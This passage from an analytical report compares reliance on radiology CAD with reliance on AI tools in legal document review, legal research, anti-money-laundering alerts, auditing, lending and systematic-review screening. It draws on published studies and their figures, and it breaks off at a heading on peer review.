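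Lasting loss of skill would be a particular problem for remedies that ask readers to read the image before seeing the AI's output, because those remedies depend on the reader's own skill. It would also make AI look more helpful than it was in any study that compared the same doctors with and without it, as a careless first reading could in the early CAD studies.

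## What does the radiology record predict for legal review?

If lawyers use AI as radiologists used CAD, three things should follow.

- Lawyers will overlook what the tool does not flag.
- The tool's own accuracy will overstate the accuracy of the lawyer and the tool together.
- Gains will depend on the order of work and the cost of checking.

Evidence from legal work is mostly consistent with the radiology record, although few of the studies tested what lawyers do when a tool misses something. The surprises were that law students benefited from using AI at the start of a task, before they had formed their own view, and that judges often ignored the risk scores they received.

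### Finding documents for a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. Lawyers search their client's files and hand over the "responsive" documents, meaning those that match the request. This search is the closest legal parallel to screening, because responsive documents are often rare and a lawyer who misses one usually doesn't find out.

In legal review, recall is the share of responsive documents that a search finds, which radiologists call sensitivity. Precision is the share of selected documents that are responsive, which they call positive predictive value.

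Lawyers can badly overestimate what share of the relevant documents a search has found. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), Blair and Maron tested IBM's search software on about 40,000 documents from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the defence lawyers made 51 requests. Paralegals searched by keyword until the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the parts of the collection most likely to contain missed documents, and the lawyers judged the relevance of these samples without knowing where they came from. On the 40 requests scored, the searches had found an average of about 20% of the relevant documents.

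The lawyers could see their precision but not their recall. On average, 79 of every 100 documents they received were relevant, which must have reassured them. But at 20% recall, they would have missed another 316 relevant documents.

This is good evidence that people overrate a search when they can't see what it left out. It is weaker evidence about AI second opinions, because the lawyers never read the rest of the files, whereas a radiologist using CAD has the whole mammogram in front of her.

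Having people read every document doesn't solve the problem either. Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011) compared machine-assisted searches with manual review on 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Two teams, from the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, combined software with human judgement and read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the documents. For the manual review, law students and professional reviewers read samples of about 7,000 documents per topic.

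| Average over five topics | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-assisted | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Manual | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision was highly significant, but the difference in recall was not. Manual recall varied from 25% on one topic to 80% on another.

The manual reviewers' precision was low largely because responsive documents were rare, as cancers are in mammography. On one topic, the published figures imply that only about 2,500 documents, or 0.3% of the collection, were responsive. Manual reviewers would have found 76% of these and correctly rejected about 96% of the rest. But they would have wrongly selected the other 4%, about 36,000 documents, so only one in 20 of their selections would have been right.

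Many of the manual reviewers' misses were clear errors. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents that the manual reviewers had rejected and a machine-assisted team had found. They classed 65% of these rejections as inarguable errors, such as rejecting an email about a morning of shredding when the topic was the destruction of documents, and only 4% as debatable. However, Cormack had worked on the Waterloo searches, and the answer key probably favoured the teams, because a senior lawyer reconsidered a manual reviewer's decision only if a team appealed against it.

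These searches resemble triage more than CAD, because the software mainly chose what people should read. In Waterloo's four searches, a person still read every document the team selected.

### What happens when reviewers have the final say

A tool's recall can fall sharply once people have to approve its selections. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. One used aiR, a generative AI tool from Relativity. The other used older Relativity software, which learns from reviewers' decisions which documents to show them next. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the AI found 88% of the responsive documents, while the older software and its 24-person review team found 64%.

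Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that the 88% counts everything aiR selected, while the 64% counts only documents that the reviewers also accepted. They recalculated each result both ways.

| Recall | Software decides alone | Reviewers must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older software | 97% | 64% |

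Requiring the reviewers' agreement removed about a third of the responsive documents in both cases. A law firm that bought aiR for its 88% recall and kept its usual review would probably be disappointed. The older software had sent the reviewers 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, so its 97% does not make it better.

The reviewers also removed irrelevant documents. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. In that sample, aiR alone selected about 224 documents, 64 of them responsive. The older software and the reviewers together selected about 120, 47 of them responsive. Whether 17 more responsive documents justify about 87 more irrelevant ones depends on the case.

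This is only indirect evidence about how people respond to AI. The reviewers made their decisions using the older software, so the 59.5% was calculated from two separate sets of judgements. Reviewers who knew that aiR had selected a document might have accepted more of its selections, both correct and wrong.

The calculation also treats one expert as right. To measure agreement, researchers divide the number of documents that two people both select by the number that at least one of them selects. The expert and the reviewers scored 0.32. In earlier research, pairs of professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35, and one expert who judged the same documents at different times scored between 0.60 and 0.81 against himself. Some of the lost third therefore comes from differences of opinion about what the request covered.

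Software trained on reviewers' decisions may even agree with the expert more than the reviewers do. Cormack and Grossman trained their own program on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, and it scored 0.36 against the expert, compared with 0.32 for the reviewers. The difference is small, but it may have arisen because the program learned the reviewers' general pattern without copying their random mistakes.

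An earlier competition also showed no clear benefit from human help. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that a fully automatic method scored 0.71 on a measure that balances recall and precision, while two efforts in which people helped select documents scored 0.67 and 0.51. The methods may have differed in other ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of human help.

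### Highlighted text instead of prompts

The nearest legal equivalent to a CAD prompt is highlighted text. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. The students were randomly assigned AI highlighting, an AI summary, both or neither. Students with highlighting alone answered the questions in 941 seconds on average, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds that students without AI took. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

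The students did not do measurably worse on any question, including those whose answers the AI had left unmarked. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the prediction that people overlook what a tool does not flag. Each question told the students what to look for, and they could usually tell when they had found it, whereas a radiologist doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The researchers also used only complaints for which two lawyers had judged the AI's summary good enough to publish, so the experiment shows little about how students would cope with a bad tool.

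### Sampling what the software rejected

Lawyers can find what a tool missed much sooner than radiologists can, by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 documents are responsive. The software selects 2,000 documents, 1,500 of them responsive, so its recall is 75%. A random sample of 1,000 from the 98,000 rejected documents would contain about five of the 500 it missed. Reading the sample would take about six hours at 22 seconds per document, the Waterloo team's pace in the first phase of its searches.

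The estimate would be rough, because a count of five has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true recall could be anywhere from 57% to 90%. A larger sample would narrow the range. Even with the rough estimate, the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study would have had a warning.

Lawyers have a legal reason to check, because the federal rules require them to certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and require courts to treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond. Courts have accepted older forms of computer-assisted review since 2012, but Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) says no authority has yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive.

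Another law firm's guidance, Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), covers the use of AI to identify documents that a client may withhold as privileged, such as confidential legal advice. It treats human review of the AI's classifications as part of the supervising lawyer's responsibility. But if lawyers review only the documents that the AI picked out, they will catch its false alarms but not the privileged documents it missed.

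### Errors in AI legal research

Legal research tools answer a lawyer's question in prose and cite cases in support, which is very different from marking an image. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024. Each tool searched a database for relevant documents, and a language model then wrote an answer from them. The researchers called an answer a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

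Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six and gave incomplete answers to 62%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

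These rates are a poor guide to current tools. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) urges caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. AI models have also improved. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* describes an experiment in which law professors compared answers to 40 questions of the kind that first-year students ask about contract law. They preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time. But a good explanation for a student may still contain a wrong citation. The types of error that Magesh and colleagues found also still matter, because some are much harder to catch than others.

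A lawyer who relies on an invented citation makes a commission error. She can easily avoid this by looking up the case and finding that it does not exist. At one minute per citation, checking 30 takes half an hour.

A real case with a false description takes more work to check than an invented case. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Because the case exists, the lawyer has to read the opinion to find the mistake. Longer answers add to the work because they contain more statements to check. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

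A missing precedent is the hardest error to notice. Lexis+ AI answered one question with the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Casey*, a case the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and did set that test, so a lawyer who checked only those two facts would find nothing wrong. Most American lawyers would know about *Dobbs*, and legal databases warn users when a court has overruled a case. But there may be no such warning if the AI leaves out an obscure case that would have changed the answer. To find it, the lawyer has to repeat the research the tool was supposed to save her, and even then she can't be certain nothing is missing.

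Lawyers still file invented citations. Checking a citation is easy, but that doesn't help if a lawyer in a hurry skips the check. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* lists several lawyers whose use of AI went wrong. A Colorado court temporarily suspended one, and courts in New York and Iowa imposed fines. In 2026 a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career resigned after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing.

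We can't estimate how often AI misleads lawyers from the number of known incidents, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. The known incidents also overrepresent invented citations, which judges and opponents can easily spot, and underrepresent court decisions that were misdescribed or left out.

Many court rules also seem better suited to catching invented citations than missing precedents. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. Disclosure gives the judge and the opponent a reason to check the citations, but it doesn't tell them which precedent is missing.

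### Should lawyers use AI first or last?

Trials with law students show that AI can speed up legal drafting and, with newer tools, improve it. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the least skilled students gained the most.

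Daniel Schwarcz then led a trial of two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview and a legal research tool called Vincent. Each of 127 students completed two tasks without AI and two with each tool, according to Law Quadrangle (2025). Both tools substantially improved the quality of the students' work in four of the six tasks, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

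A 2026 trial by Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota gives the best evidence on the order of work. About 100 students worked through four tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law, according to Midwest Frontier AI, whose author commented on a draft of the study.

| Task | Early-AI group | Late-AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five sources | AI | No AI |
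| Answer questions from memory | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the resulting memo | AI | AI |

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved the summaries by 50% to 70%. Early use of AI did not weaken students' understanding, though the researchers had expected it to. Students who had used AI early did better when applying the rule without it. In the final task, AI often improved weak memos but sometimes made strong ones worse.

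This seems to conflict with the advice that mammogram readers should look for themselves first. But the students could consult their own summaries while applying the rule, so the early-AI group had better notes to work from and may not have reasoned any better. The students also had all the sources they needed, so the trial could not test whether a lawyer who starts with AI on an open-ended question would fail to look for a precedent that the AI left out.

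The harm to strong memos is also uncertain. Some of these memos probably scored well partly by luck, so their scores would tend to fall on a second marking whatever the students did. Neither group revised without AI, so the trial can't separate this effect from the AI's. The students also had only 20 minutes to revise, which may have been too little to check the AI's changes.

### Judges and risk scores

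Some American judges receive a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Nielsen and colleagues reviewed studies of these scores, most of which found small or inconsistent effects on judges' decisions.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores in 2002, aiming to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Sentences for defendants with low scores changed relative to those for defendants with high scores, but the overall incarceration rate did not fall. When judges departed from the scores, they were more lenient toward young defendants and less lenient toward Black defendants. Even a fair score can therefore lead to unfair results if judges follow it for some people and override it for others.

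Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested a score for pretrial decisions in a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. In their preliminary results, the score had little effect overall, though it tended to widen existing differences in how men and women were treated. It did not change the influence of race.

Other places had different results. In a randomised trial in Polk County, Iowa, the same type of score led to more lenient decisions in some cases and harsher ones in others. In Travis County, Texas, judges detained fewer people before trial after the county introduced scores, and racial disparities did not grow. Other policy changes made at the same time may explain some of this variation, especially in studies without random assignment.

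Stevenson found in 2018 that the scores' effects also shrank over time, probably because judges went back to their old habits. The hospital radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, by contrast, accepted more of the AI's findings as they gained experience. A radiologist can often confirm a blood clot by looking at the scan again, but a judge has no similar way to confirm a risk score.

A judge who disagrees with a risk score is not necessarily making a mistake. She may think that a young defendant deserves another chance even if the risk is high. Researchers also can't fully check her predictions, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

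### Where the comparison with radiology breaks down

A fluent AI memo may encourage more reliance than a CAD prompt, which leaves the judgement to the radiologist. The memo supplies a conclusion and the argument for it, so a lawyer can adopt both without forming her own view. In that respect it is more like the complete and sometimes wrong classifications that radiologists saw in the Cologne experiment.

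Legal questions also often lack a single correct answer. A biopsy can usually settle whether a woman has cancer, but two competent lawyers can disagree about what a case means. Law professor Eric Posner discusses this problem in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. AI models applied the legal rules without mistakes, but he suggests this may be a weakness as well as a strength, because human judging has never been purely mechanical. A test that rewards strict rule-following would make AI look better than one that also rewards judgement.

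The biggest advantage law has over radiology is an opponent who gains from finding mistakes. If a lawyer's brief leaves out a precedent that hurts her case, the other side has a strong reason to find it, and a judge then decides between them. This is like double reading with arbitration, except that the second reader wants to prove the first one wrong. It works less well when the opponent has no lawyer or uses a tool that misses the same cases, and a client who asks for private advice gets no such check. In document review, an opponent can't examine files she never received, so she is least able to catch the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

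## What does the radiology record predict for financial review?

The radiology record suggests that where real problems are rare, most alerts will be false and reviewers will learn to dismiss them. It also suggests that reviewers who trust the alerts will look less carefully at everything else.

In monitoring for money laundering, about 96 in 100 alerts lead to no report. Nobody knows how much laundering goes unflagged, because banks can rarely count what they miss. Auditors have undervalued evidence because it came from AI. In lending, people have sometimes improved on a model's output, mostly when they had information the model lacked.

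### How an alert becomes a report

Banks have to look for money laundering, which means hiding the criminal origin of money. Most use fixed rules that raise an alert when, for instance, a transaction exceeds a certain amount. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, describes the next steps in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). An employee decides whether the alert is a false alarm. If it might be real, she gathers more information and opens a case. A reviewer then either files a suspicious activity report or records why the case does not need one.

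The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 American banks, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports, or about four per 100 alerts. At banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Based on the same survey, FinCEN assumes that 42% of cases lead to a report. Together these figures give a rough picture of what happens to 1,000 alerts.

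| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 |
| Cases | about 95 |
| Suspicious activity reports | 40 |
| Follow-up inquiries from law enforcement | 1 or 2 |

That is about one inquiry per 600 alerts, not far from the estimated one correct prompt in 445 for CAD in screening. The true yield was probably lower, because the banks' reports included fraud while their alerts covered only money laundering.

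A report can still be useful if nobody follows it up at the time. According to the ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing from a financial institution. But these filings include more than 20 million routine reports of large cash transactions a year, and a related filing may not have helped the investigation.

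The prediction about false alerts is therefore correct, but it is less clear that investigators have learned to dismiss real ones. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on simulating laundering data, suggests that many false alerts can instead lead investigators to report doubtful transactions to be safe. It also says that investigators sometimes close real cases by mistake. Authorities give banks little feedback, so neither error is easy to detect.

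### Fewer false alerts, more missed laundering

Banks keep real transactions confidential, as *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) points out, so researchers often use artificial data. The advantage of artificial data is that they know exactly which transactions are laundering.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compared simple rules with machine learning on 1.43 million artificial transactions, 1,697 of them laundering. The rules flagged very large transactions and cross-border transactions between banks.

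| | Simple rules | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | about 150,000 | 72 |
| Laundering transactions caught | 525 | 64 |
| Laundering transactions missed | 1,172 | 1,633 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 0.35% | 89% |
| Share of laundering caught | 31% | 4% |

The rules wrongly flagged only about 10% of honest transactions. But honest transactions outnumbered laundering by more than 800 to one, so about 285 of every 286 alerts were false. If each alert took five minutes to check, investigators would spend 12,500 hours on them, or 24 hours for each laundering transaction caught. They could check all 72 machine-learning alerts in six hours.

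Investigators would probably much prefer the machine-learning system because nearly nine in ten of its alerts were right, but they would not see that it had missed 96% of the laundering. High precision misled the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study in the same way. A lower threshold would catch more laundering but also produce more false alerts.

With the simple rules, the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that a transaction is legitimate. About one in 1,090 unflagged transactions was laundering, compared with one in 843 of all transactions. Yet a bank that relies on alerts does not routinely review unflagged transactions. The system is designed this way, so they would go without routine review even if no investigator trusted the rules.

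Sampling unflagged transactions is also less practical than sampling rejected documents in a lawsuit. At a rate of one missed case per 1,090 unflagged transactions, an investigator would have to check about 5,500 to find five, and she might not recognise them. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that laundering also has no direct victim who might report it.

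### Sorting the alerts

A bank can also keep its rules and use machine learning to decide which alerts deserve attention. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, tested this on about half a million transfers that a real bank's rules had flagged. Fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts were suspicious. The model could remove 80% of the false alerts while keeping over 90% of the true ones.

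Suppose 30 of 1,000 flagged accounts are suspicious. After the model sorts them, investigators would check 221 accounts, 27 of them suspicious. That is about one in eight, instead of one in 33, but the model would miss three suspicious accounts. An earlier test at the Norwegian bank DNB was less favourable, with a model that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025).

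Eddin and colleagues counted an account as suspicious if the bank had reported one of its transfers, so their model learned to predict what investigators would report, including any reports made out of caution. They also gave it only transfers that the rules had already flagged, so the test can't show whether it would catch laundering that the rules miss. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells software of this kind.

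#### Does a low score reduce effort?

Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed a European bank as it tried two ways of using a model's risk scores. In one, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, investigators saw the scores and made every decision themselves.

Investigators who saw the scores risked putting less effort into alerts with low scores and more into those with high scores. One said that a high priority "influences me quite a bit". This is what the radiology record predicts, but the evidence comes from interviews, and the study did not measure whether investigators missed more laundering. Spending less time on low-risk alerts can also be sensible if the scores are accurate.

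The bank had a dedicated team check the alerts that the software closed automatically, but no separate team had the job of checking the low-scoring alerts that investigators closed after seeing the scores. So although automatic closing sounds riskier, a bank might discover the software's mistakes sooner by checking a sample of automatically closed alerts than by showing investigators the scores and assuming they will catch the mistakes.

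*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested professional fraud analysts with and without a model's score. With the score, they worked faster than with the transaction data alone, but their accuracy and the share of fraud they caught were both about 10% lower. They were right 51% of the time with the score and 59% with the score and one type of explanation, though these figures come from only 200 and 300 transactions.

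The transactions in the experiment had scores near the model's decision threshold, where the score is least informative about whether a transaction is fraudulent. Human reviewers often get these cases. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a system that sends analysts only transactions scoring between 500 and 617. The radiologists in Agarwal's study also did worse with AI when its estimate fell in the uncertain middle range. If software decides the clear cases and people decide the doubtful ones, it may be better to hide the score from the reviewers.

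### Auditors who discount AI

Auditors check a company's accounts, including estimates such as how much of its lending it expects to lose. If the evidence contradicts the company's estimate, the auditor can propose an adjustment. In the experiment reported in *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors contradictory evidence from either their firm's AI system or a human specialist. Auditors who received it from the AI proposed smaller adjustments.

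Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice more heavily when it comes from a computer than when the same advice comes from a person. Suppose a company values its loans at $100 million, but they are worth $90 million. An auditor who fully accepts correct evidence from software proposes a $10 million adjustment. An auditor who gives that evidence half weight proposes $5 million, which leaves the loans overvalued by $5 million. Better software would not fix the remaining error unless the auditor also gave its evidence more weight.

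False prompts gave radiologists good reason to doubt CAD, but false alarms do not explain why the auditors gave the same evidence less weight when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists*, suggest that auditors judge evidence by its source as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about its content.

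The discount was larger when the company had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs, where one might expect people to trust software most. Perhaps objective inputs made the company's own figure easier to defend, so the auditors felt less need to accept the AI's. Auditors may also find it easier to set aside a machine's evidence than a colleague's when accepting it would mean arguing with a paying client. The experiment's main result does not establish either explanation.

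It also doesn't prove that the auditors were wrong. An auditor who knows nothing about a new system's record could reasonably trust it less than a specialist whose training she understands. That lower trust becomes a mistake if it persists after the system has proved as reliable as the specialist. The Gies College of Business (2025) describes a later study by two of the same researchers, in which auditors' reliance on AI depended partly on how the firm described the system's ability to adapt.

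Some remedies for over-reliance could make under-reliance worse. A strong warning that the software is often wrong helped laypeople ignore CAD's misplaced prompts, but it might lead an auditor to discount good evidence even further. Firms need to know whether their staff rely on the software too much or too little before they choose training.

### Has AI made audits better?

The best evidence of a benefit comes from restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Fedyk, Hodson and Khimich (2022) used employees' résumés to measure how much audit firms had invested in AI staff. An increase of one standard deviation in recent investment was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement. If 100 in every 1,000 audits would otherwise have been followed by a restatement, that would mean five fewer restatements.

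*Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process* also reports that the same increase was associated with a 3.6% fall in the number of accounting employees after three years and a 7.1% fall after four. Fewer restatements with fewer accountants is encouraging. But firms that hire more AI specialists may differ from other firms in ways that also affect audit quality, and restatements count only errors that someone later finds. The résumés also can't show how auditors responded when AI contradicted a client. AI could have improved audits on average even if auditors often gave it too little weight.

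The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, reviewed how the largest British audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor automated tools, some of which use AI. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found "no formal monitoring" to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mainly counted how many audit teams used the more common tools, typically to manage software licences.

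A usage count would not reveal the behaviour in Commerford's experiment, because an auditor who runs a tool and sets aside its result still counts as a user. Nor would it reveal over-reliance. To detect both, a firm would have to compare the tool's output with the auditor's decision and with what later turned out to be true. The firms described their processes in 2024, when they were planning to improve their monitoring, so some may have improved it since.

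In 2026 the FRC issued guidance on generative AI and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. The guidance sets out how firms can reduce the risks to audit quality, but it does not measure whether quality has improved.

### When people improve on the model

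Lending offers better evidence on human judgement, because lenders eventually learn whether borrowers repay. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores. They randomly gave half of a large group of lenders a slider to adjust the score using their own judgement. Sutherland (2021) reports in *Technology is changing lending* that when lenders departed from the model's recommended credit limit, late payments fell more and sales orders grew more.

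The researchers assigned the slider at random, but the lenders chose when to use it. The result supports letting people adjust the score when they see a reason to, but does not imply that they would do better by adjusting every score.

Replacing human judgement altogether also improved results in *Rise of the Machines*, an experiment in car lending. Algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, where one might have expected experience to help. The gap was wider where the loan staff's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

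These findings are compatible if human judgement helps mainly when the person has extra information and a reason to use it well. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender whose officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used "soft information", and less when their interests diverged from the company's. According to *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, soft information included the reasons for a lawsuit or cash-flow problem and whether the borrower had family support.

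A loan officer who learns why a customer's income fell has evidence the model may lack. Patients' clinical histories helped the radiologists in Agarwal's study for the same reason.

In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The same encouragement might not help auditors who already give AI less weight than they give a specialist.

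Stock analysis shows a similar division of strengths. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst that predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. It did best when information was plentiful and easy to obtain. People did better when a company was in financial distress or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. Combining the two substantially reduced extreme errors.

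But the AI made the final prediction in the combined version, as *Discussion* points out. The study therefore shows that analysts' opinions contain useful information, but it doesn't show that analysts would use the AI's opinion well. In the test of CAD on request, a formula also combined the radiologists' and CAD's opinions slightly better than the radiologists did. When an organisation can measure outcomes, it may do better to feed human judgements into a model than to give people the model's output and let them decide.

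### Criminals, unknown outcomes and fines

A launderer can learn what a bank looks for and adapt, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance to avoid CAD. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) compares laundering to a deliberate attack on the detection system. A model that performed well on last year's cases could therefore get worse even if nobody changes the software, and publishing how the model works could speed up the decline.

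How much launderers know is uncertain. Smurfing is splitting a large payment into several that fall below the alert threshold. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) looked for an excess of such payments in real transaction data and found none. In simulations, its method could detect smurfing that affected as few as 0.1% to 0.5% of transactions, so it could have missed rarer smurfing. The method also relied on untested assumptions about how launderers behave.

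Investigations of suspicious customers can take months, and Gerlings and Constantiou note that banks rarely hear the outcome of their reports. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a recall was justified, but a bank investigator may never learn whether her suspicion was right. Experience therefore does little to help her judge when to trust an alert.

Penalties also push banks towards reporting too much. FinCEN's estimates imply that, for a company other than a bank or credit union, writing and storing a simple report takes about 20 minutes longer than documenting a decision not to file. The extra time costs roughly $12.60 at FinCEN's average labour cost. If failing to report a real case would cost the company $100,000, filing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of laundering exceeded about one in 8,000. This calculation only illustrates the incentive, because fines usually punish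 wider failures rather than a single missed case. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, an industry representative's 2018 statement to the US Senate, describes the consequences of missteps as "draconian".

American regulators have proposed to change that incentive. Under a rule FinCEN (2026) proposed in April, a bank with a properly established programme would face certain regulatory actions only for the most serious failures in carrying it out. FinCEN would also consider a bank's responsible use of AI when deciding on enforcement, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). In October 2026 Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposals. It also reported a $125 million penalty against UBS Financial Services for wilful violations, the largest FinCEN has imposed on a broker-dealer.

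If the rule takes effect, banks could more safely let software close weak alerts. But AI that drafts reports would make them less work to file, so banks would find it worthwhile to file on even weaker suspicions. A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to increase the number of reports without necessarily improving them, which would leave law enforcement with more false alarms to sort through.

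## What does the radiology record predict for scientific review?

The radiology record predicts that AI comments will steer reviewers towards the flaws the AI mentions, and that reviewers will miss more of the flaws it leaves out. The record also predicts that an AI opinion will add little where the AI has the same blind spots as the reviewer or the author.

In the closest direct test, researchers who used ChatGPT to check published studies found fewer major errors than researchers who worked without it, which supports the prediction about missed flaws. In large peer-review trials, AI help made reviews slightly longer and had no clear effect on decisions, but nobody counted the flaws that reviewers missed. AI looks more useful for screening abstracts independently. In mathematics, a proof checker can completely take over the search for invalid steps.

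### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. Reviewers search databases, discard irrelevant records based on their titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full. Two people normally screen the records independently and settle their disagreements, much like double reading with arbitration.

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three AI models on five reviews. In the largest review, only 20 of 3,966 records were eligible. That is about five per 1,000, the same as the rate of cancer in American breast screening. The ranges in the table cover all five reviews.

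| Model | Eligible studies found | Reduction in screening work |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 90–100% | 62–97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–100% | 65–97% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77–89% | 76–99% |

The model that saved the most work also missed the most studies. These sensitivities are imprecise because a review with 20 eligible studies is a small test. Even a model that found all 20 could have a true sensitivity as low as 83%.

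A larger study shows how much precision depends on prevalence. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* first tested several models on a balanced set of 800 records, where up to 93% of a model's selections were correct. On 119,695 records from the searches behind 23 published reviews, the best models still found 76% to 100% of the eligible studies, but only 0.4% to 9.6% of their selections were correct. CAD's prompts lose precision in the same way when the software moves from the laboratory to the clinic.

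False alarms do less harm in abstract screening than in radiology, where they can lead to needless biopsies. A wrongly selected abstract wastes only a few minutes of someone's time, but at a precision of 0.4%, a person would have to read 250 selected records for each eligible study.

On the balanced set, the best model found every eligible study, while the human screeners found at most 77.5%. This comparison overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers used the same set to choose the best combinations of model and instructions. Still, it suggests that a single human screener misses enough studies to make a second opinion worthwhile.

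Some disagreements between AI and people are harmless. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o selected as few as 58% of the records that people had passed at the abstract stage of one review, but it selected every study that people included after reading the full text. It could cut the work by an estimated 65% to 85%. However, human decisions were the answer key, so a study that the screeners had wrongly rejected would not count as a miss.

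These experiments mainly measure how well the software's decisions match people's, not what a screener does after seeing the software's decisions. A screener who sees that the AI has rejected a doubtful record may reject it too, as some mammogram readers did when CAD left an area unmarked. A review team can avoid this by hiding the AI's decisions until the human screener has finished. It can also read a random sample of the records that both rejected, as lawyers can with rejected documents.

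Standards for judging AI-assisted systematic reviews have not kept up with the use of AI. According to *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, review authors often document their use of AI poorly, which makes it hard for readers to tell where AI was used and with what safeguards.

### What AI help has changed in peer review

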